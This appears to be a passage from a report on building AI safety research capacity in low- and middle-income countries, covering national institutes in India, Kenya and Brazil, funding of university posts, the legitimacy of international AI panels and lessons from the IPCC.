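India's AI safety institute shows how long it can take to turn an announcement into a working institution. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced it in January 2025 as a central hub with universities and companies attached. In March 2026, a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute as already at work. But ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament in July that it "is being established". In October, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, was still looking forward to its "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

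IndiaAI explains in its call for partners that each partner institution is to set up its own "cell" to carry out technical work that the centre assigns. Thirteen projects under the Safe & Trusted AI programme are already in place, so Indian researchers are getting public money for safety work before the institute formally exists. If the 2025 budget still holds and those projects receive all of it, they will get an average of about $180,000 each.

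Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complains that India has not yet produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Safety tests in Indian languages do exist, including IndicSafe and Indi-RomCoM, so he probably means tests that Indians developed independently and that leading developers use. An institute with permanent staff could maintain such a test for years, whereas tools built by 13 separate projects may not be updated after each project's grant ends.

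Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes but has no institute of its own. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that the country joined as the only African member, represented by the president's technology envoy, Philip Thigo. In June 2026 the government created a cabinet committee to coordinate AI policy. A draft policy would add a steering committee, a council set up by law and a secretariat in the technology ministry. None of the bodies described in CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* is a safety institute, although the council or the secretariat could perhaps house one.

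Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly safety forum under the African Union. They found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the states measured. A shared institute makes sense when few countries could run their own, but the proposal still needs a host, a budget and governments willing to pay.

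Brazil said at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that it would build an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. The think tanks CEBRI and ITS Rio have proposed a different body, an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, which would give technical advice but have no regulatory powers. It is designed for a country that mostly uses other countries' models. The proposed institute has no legal mandate or budget. The main AI bill before Brazil's Congress could have provided both, but it doesn't create an institute. No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute.

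The consortium funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, by contrast, started work in April 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA, Consortium Partners Launch Pan-Africanism Project on AI Governance in Africa* describes a four-year project to study African AI policies, survey the public in several countries and support campaigners. Its three civil society partners are Media Rights Agenda, the Association for Progressive Communications and the Media Foundation for West Africa. The work concerns governance and includes no technical safety research.

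The University of Bremen leads the project, which is a little awkward because the project aims to counter "digital colonialism", according to ZeMKI's *Fostering Digital Pan-Africanism in AI Governance through Evidence and Action*. Strathmore University in Nairobi is only an associated partner. If the four full members shared the grant equally, each would have about €117,000 a year, enough for a small team. Four years is also longer than most safety groups can plan for. But when the grant ends in March 2030, any posts it pays for will need new money.

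| Institution | State in late 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Global Center on AI Governance | Working, with a team of 13 | Several governments, foundations and companies |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Working | Multi-year British and Canadian grant |
| Volkswagen Foundation consortium | Working, on governance only | €1.87 million until March 2030 |
| India's AI safety institute | 13 projects in place, institute not formally constituted | Public funds through the IndiaAI Mission |
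| Kenya's AI safety institute | None, despite a seat in the international network | None |
| African AI Safety Institute | Proposed | None |
| Brazil's AI safety institute | Announced by the government, with a separate think tank proposal | None |

### Choosing a home and paying for posts

Universities are best suited to research that takes years because they have students, can award degrees and don't close when one donor leaves. But they are slow to create posts in a new subject. No Latin American university has a technical alignment laboratory with permanent academic staff, so researchers around the Buenos Aires hub do much of their work in short competitions and have nowhere to develop promising results over several years. JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi, Kenya, opened a centre in December 2025 that trains people in AI generally. Adding one safety researcher to a centre like that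 would be much easier than founding a new centre.

Independent non-profits can move faster than universities. The Global Center on AI Governance is in its second year, and its staff have already produced more than 45 publications and run certificate courses at three South African universities. But a non-profit can't award doctorates, and it has to raise the money for all its salaries again every few years. The centre and the University of Cape Town jointly run the African Hub, so the centre can hire someone for a two-year project while the university takes on a doctoral student. If either loses its funding, the other can keep the data and finish the work.

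Government institutes have the best claim to official information and a steady budget, and their staff can take part in joint international tests. But they are poorly suited to research that embarrasses the government, and a new minister may change their purpose. A regional body could spread the cost of expensive work across many countries. For example, one team could maintain tests in 25 languages for the whole continent, instead of 25 national teams each needing their own engineers. But many governments would have to agree where to put it and keep paying their share.

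For most countries, one or two university posts would be a more realistic start than an institute. If a lecturer in Nairobi costs $30,000 a year, a donor would have to give $750,000 to fund the post permanently, assuming the endowment can safely yield 4% a year. That is almost as much as the estimated total of Coefficient Giving's capacity grants in Latin America.

A temporary subsidy is far cheaper. The donor could pay the full salary for two years, then 75%, 50% and 25% over the next three, while the university pays the rest. This would cost the donor $105,000 per post, so $800,000 would start seven posts. Even a donor who expects dangerous AI within three years might find this arrangement attractive, because the lecturer can begin research and supervision immediately.

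The university could break its promise in the sixth year, after the donor has already paid. Some universities did take over such posts under DELTAS, but a budget crisis or a new vice-chancellor could change a university's plans. The donor could hold back part of the money, perhaps $20,000 for the lecturer's students and computing, until the university signs a permanent contract.

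## Research capacity and legitimate governance of AI

Governments have begun to agree on how to test advanced AI systems, and their agreements will affect many people whose countries had little part in them. Advocates of more research capacity in low- and middle-income countries often argue that it would make such agreements more legitimate. A lecturer with a secure post in Nairobi, for example, could advise Kenya's diplomats as well as students.

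Political scientists commonly divide legitimacy into three parts: whether the people affected have a say (input), whether the procedure is fair and open (throughput), and whether the results serve them (output).

### Agreeing on a test for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a group of governments wants a common test of whether an AI model can break into computer systems without human help. Any model that scores above an agreed level will need extra safeguards before release.

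Someone has to choose which simulated systems the model will attack. An American team might build a copy of a company's office network. Kenya would want a mobile-money service on the list, because so many Kenyans depend on one. A diplomat can ask for this, but the other governments will probably move on unless Kenya also has engineers who can supply a working simulation.

Testing whether a model can break into a computer system involves choices that a non-specialist wouldn't think to question. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking in on each attempt and the testers allow one attempt, it will usually fail. If they allow 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real attackers can try as often as they like. A delegation without an experienced evaluator would learn only that the model had failed, because nobody would know to ask how many attempts it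 had and which tools it could use, and then check the logs.

Even a good test helps Kenyans only if somebody acts on the result, so the central bank needs staff who can tell whether a result means that mobile-money companies must fix something this week. If criminals use an open-weight model that the governments never tested, a local team could run the test itself.

### Who takes part now

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit. It found that 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's members, had joined none of them, while seven had joined all of them. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. No other country could have joined all seven, so the number that joined none is more informative.

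Participation has since widened, but how much depends on which role one counts.

| Body | Role counted | Total | From low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members, by country | 40 | 17 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Countries that nominated advisers | 29 | 11 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Senior advisers, by employer | 24 | 3 |
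| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Writers and chair, by employer | 34 | 1 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Members | 10 | 1 |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the broadest of these bodies and summarises existing research in a yearly report. Governments approved its members by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

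The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight members from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, 12 from Asia and the Middle East, 12 from Europe, and four from the United States, Canada and Australia. Four of the eight Africans work at universities in Europe or North America. Two work at African universities (Pretoria in South Africa and Makerere in Uganda), one runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and one heads a company. When an Egyptian professor in Zürich holds a seat, the experience and contacts that come with it will mostly benefit colleagues in Zürich, even if the professor understands Egypt very well, and a university in Cairo will be no better able to advise its government.

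The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 34 writers, including the chair. Thirty-one work at institutions in high-income countries, two are independent, and one works at Concordia AI in China. None lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Governments, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to an advisory panel, which provided "technical feedback only". The writers had full discretion over the content.

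The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network of AI safety institutes took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego. Britain coordinates the network, and Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income country. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that the network has finished its first guidance document, which covers matters such as how to bring out a model's full abilities and which logs to keep. These same details decided the result in the hacking example.

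China and India aren't members, although they rank second and fifth in the world for published safety research. Kenya is a member but has no institute of its own. Membership evidently depends on diplomacy at least as much as on research.

China has founded a rival forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries are participating and that India is not among them. Silva's *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) reports that Brazil is a founding member and the United States has stayed out. A government that feels ignored in one forum can now turn to another, which gives it some bargaining power. But a country with only a few AI specialists now has more meetings for them to cover.

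Broad membership doesn't make the panel's procedure fair. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, points out that four panel members work mainly for American technology companies. One of them, an Ethiopian who runs Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya, widens the panel's geography but also adds to its ties with industry. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. The resolution that created the panel was vague about its rules, and at the vote in February Britain urged the members to agree on working procedures and publish them.

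### The paradox of participation

Marie-Therese Png, a scholar of AI governance, describes a "paradox of participation" in which institutions can include people from the Global South while the harms to their countries continue. These participants are invited after others have set the priorities and allocated the resources.

For instance, a Malawian economist might be asked to comment on a long draft report about AI risks. She points out that it ignores automated decisions about farm loans. The writers agree, but they settled the scope a year ago and have spent the research budget. They add a paragraph and thank her in the acknowledgements. This adds a Malawian to the list of contributors without making Malawian farmers any safer. In the terms used earlier for joint projects, she has neither design authority nor infrastructure authority.

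It is harder to show that this has happened in practice. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope, it also left out bias and environmental damage, which are prominent concerns in African writing on AI safety. This looks like Png's paradox, but Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They don't report which countries' advisers wanted the change, and some from poorer countries may have supported it.

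TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* summarises a series of events, attended by more than 500 people, which concluded that civil society's part in the AI summits "remains largely symbolic", particularly for groups from the Global South. People who already held this view were probably more likely to attend.

In the negotiations over the UN panel, countries disagreed about who would set its priorities. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's independence protects it from governments that want to suppress a finding, but it also means that a ministry in Lusaka can't make the panel study farm loans. After the vote, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core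 issue", though the panel's members are free to ignore the request.

### What climate science tried

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked on this problem for decades. Its authors are volunteers who assess published research, and governments approve the summaries. For its current assessment, the IPCC appointed 664 experts, 51% of them from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states). For the previous assessment, it appointed 721 experts, 44% of them from these countries.

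Those percentages work out to about 339 people from these countries now, up from about 317. The number from rich countries fell by about 80, so much of the increase in these countries' share came from appointing fewer people from rich countries.

As with the UN's AI panel, the global south's share of IPCC authors is smaller when counted by workplace than by citizenship. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half the authors are citizens of global south countries but only 42% work at institutions there. The 42% is generous, because Tandon counts all of Asia except Japan as global south, including wealthy countries such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief, which published Tandon's article,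 that experts from the global south often find it easier to apply through an institution in the north.

The research that IPCC authors assess is much less geographically balanced than the authors themselves. *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* (Connors and Chavelli, 2023) estimates that more than 80% of the authors cited in the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change worked in the global north. Three-quarters of the cited publications had at least one author in the United States or Britain, and only 11 were in a language other than English. Physical climate science relies on expensive computer models, so reports on floods or harvests may well cite more research from the global south.

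A Kenyan author can insist that a climate report take East African rainfall seriously, but can only cite studies that exist. Members of the UN's AI panel face the same limit. Seventeen of the 40 come from low- and middle-income countries, but the safety research they have to summarise comes mostly from the United States, China and Europe.

The IPCC and its partners have tried several remedies:

- **Shared leadership.** For the previous assessment, according to Quartz, a scientist from the global north and one from the global south led each working group together.
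- **Scholarships.** The IPCC used the money from its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize to fund doctoral students from developing countries, as PreventionWeb's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* reports.
- **Wider sources.** PreventionWeb also describes a decision to consider "grey literature", such as technical reports that never appeared in a journal. In the 2021 report, technical reports and books made up about 4% of the references.
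- **Junior posts.** For the current assessment, 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition are helping the chapter teams. InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Climate Excellence* describes their work as mainly technical support and coordination, so they will learn how an assessment works without having much say in its conclusions.

*How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) shows that the share of authors from the global south has risen over that period. It is hard to tell how much these measures contributed, because universities in China, India and Brazil were growing anyway. Only the scholarships directly add to the research that future reports can cite. The UN can change who sits on an AI panel with one vote, but changing the research available to the panel would take years of funding for salaries and doctoral places.

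### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five organisations are trying to produce some of that missing research through the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which they launched on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group; the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras; ITS Rio, a Brazilian think tank; the Global Center on AI Governance; and International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon and that independent organisations could fill the gap.

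Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year: tests in many languages, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments that buy AI systems, better evaluation methods, and a study of how well AI tools serve health workers. To show why the language work is needed, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation noted that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency.

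The network doesn't seem to have published a budget or a list of its funders. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton spoke at the launch, where industry partners promised infrastructure and data. The Global Center on AI Governance names Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation among its own partners, but this doesn't show they fund the network.

In May, Digital Futures Lab announced the network's largest project so far, a Global South AI Safety Report. According to the lab's *Issue #32*, the report will examine how people in the Global South build, use and maintain AI systems, and which safety risks arise in the process. Digital Futures Lab was one of the outside reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but by running its own report it can choose which questions to study.

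The network also has a route into the UN through Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras and sits on the UN's scientific panel. He warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. With so few specialists, the same people could easily end up writing similar tests for three networks.

### Does capacity make governance more legitimate?

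The UN panel members from Brazil and Uganda serve in a personal capacity, and nobody in those countries voted for them. A professor in Kampala may also have more in common with a professor at Stanford than with a Ugandan farmer, and training more researchers doesn't give that farmer a vote on how AI is governed.

Research capacity can give people's representatives independent evidence about AI systems. If a minister announces that a new welfare chatbot is safe, an opposition politician who doubts it needs test results from someone who doesn't work for the minister. A newspaper or a trade union could use the same results. Research supports democratic control in this way only if the findings are public and somebody is free to use them.

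That condition matters because governments don't always speak for their people. The 117 governments that voted for the panel include some that jail their critics. Such a government could use a skilled AI institute to improve its surveillance, so the effect of new capacity depends on who controls it. A country is better protected if some of its experts work at universities and independent organisations. But independent groups can also overstate how far they represent the public. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that in July two unelected coalitions of civil society groups denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy and called for "a South-led AI paradigm".

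Another objection is that expertise gives a country no power over foreign companies, which can ignore the results when their models fail a refusal test. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told an audience in New Delhi that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

The network is working on buying decisions because they could create a penalty. A company can easily ignore one small health ministry, but it would risk losing a valuable market if 20 ministries refused to buy any chatbot that failed a common test. It takes experts to write the test, update it for each new model, and check companies' promises, such as the commitment several made in New Delhi to develop multilingual performance tests.

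Countries without major labs can also negotiate together, but their influence can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. Abungu and colleagues describe how the argument that cutting carbon emissions would slow economic growth shaped climate negotiations. If governments argued similarly against strict AI safety rules, their own experts might not change their position but would give them a better idea of the risks they were accepting.

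Wide participation can also slow decisions, and AI may develop too quickly for a slow process. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. In late 2025 governments still disagreed about the timetable for the current one, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Many wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts. Both sides said they were trying to include developing countries.

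The example of the UN's AI panel suggests that the delay comes more from how governments review the drafts than from how many countries the authors come from. The panel's 40 members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments don't approve its text line by line. That speed means fewer people look for mistakes before publication. Even this panel would be too slow for an emergency, such as a dangerous model due for release next week. Governments could agree in advance on who decides in an emergency, then let a wider group examine the decision afterwards.

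The best reply to all these objections is that a country without experts must trust other people's findings. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes officials from developing countries who held senior posts at the agency though their countries had little scientific capacity in the fields they oversaw. Such officials can vote on a safety standard when no one at home can tell them whether it is sound.

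Trusting experts elsewhere is often reasonable. Most people trust their doctor without repeating the clinical trials, partly because other doctors could expose a bad one. A modest amount of capacity in many countries could provide the same kind of check. If a foreign institute publishes 20 safety findings, two of them wrong, a small team that rechecks four at random has a 37% chance of picking at least one of the errors. If ten teams in different countries each did this independently, the chance that at least one would pick an error would be 99%. Five teams could check all 20 findings if they divided the list.

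They could do so only with access to the tests and the models. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article that AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. For dangerous capabilities, publication alone therefore won't let outsiders check the most important results. Some researchers in places such as Nairobi or São Paulo would need permission to see the withheld details.
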